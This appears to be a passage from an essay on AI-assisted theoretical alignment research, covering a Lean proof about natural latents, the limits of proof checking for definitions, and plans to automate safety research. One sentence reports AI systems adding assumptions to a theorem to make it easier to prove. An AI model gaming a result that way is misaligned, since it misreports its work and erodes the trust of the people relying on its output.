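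Lorell then had a clear success with a problem about natural latents. The definition given earlier requires each part of the world to reveal the concept by itself. A looser definition requires only that, once someone has seen either part, the other adds nothing about the concept. Suppose a mirror fogs and a person gets goose pimples at about the same temperatures. The exact temperature can meet the looser definition, because someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about it from the skin. It doesn't meet the stricter one, because neither observation reveals it. The concept "a temperature at which the mirror fogs" does meet the stricter definition, because either observation is enough to tell whether it applies.

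Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a concept approximately meets the looser definition, some concept approximately meets the stricter one. They spent most of four months on the problem and announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), but one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it. In August 2026, after about a month of trying to get language models to produce a proof, Lorell published a new one in Lean. It showed that the total error of the stricter concept is at most 1,771 times that of the looser one. If the looser concept had an error of 0.001 bits, the proof guaranteed only that the stricter one's error was at most about 1.77 bits, which is more information than a yes-or-no concept contains. Other people, also working with AI, soon reduced the factor to below 7, which lowers the limit in this example to under 0.007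 bits.

This helped with a problem that had held up a theoretical program for months, but Wentworth and Lorell had already chosen the definitions and stated the conjecture. One contributor, who had used a lot of AI output to improve the result, didn't consider the result particularly important to the wider program. Another had seen AI systems add assumptions to a theorem to make it easier to prove, but could check this proof against a version of the conjecture written earlier without AI. A proof checker lets people use a proof from a system they don't trust, but there is no comparable way to check whether a definition of "goal" is the right one.

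People may also need to understand a theory before they can use it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to find new uses for the ideas in OpenAI's October results if they come to understand them, unless people leave the understanding to AI too. Developers who left AI to understand a theory of alignment would rely on an AI system's judgment about whether the theory applied to its successor.

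Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, is more hopeful. He argues that Claude's proof shows there is a period in which AI can do superhuman research and people can still trust it to work unsupervised, so automated safety research has a chance. He is mainly thinking of the enormous job of working out what the features inside a network do, which depends less on new definitions. A commenter replied that the news is good only if robust alignment exists, and suspects that it may not. In that case, even a superhuman researcher could only report that it doesn't exist. In the formula, no amount of AI labor can raise *r* above the chance that a suitable theory exists.

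AI also speeds up experiments, and if it multiplies *rt* and *e* by the same amount, the threshold doesn't change. The researchers who answered the forum question found that Claude Code had dramatically sped up their coding but done little to help with new theory, which suggests that *e* is rising faster for now. Resolution, a nonprofit with a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, is betting that this will change. It is investing heavily in automation for both theoretical and empirical projects, any of which could fail, and its founders write that "theory unlocks higher automation." They reason that a principled approach gives better filters for choosing research directions, so AI systems could do more of the work without a person judging every step. Those filters would depend on good definitions, so Resolution will need some of the theory it hopes to automate before it can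 build them.
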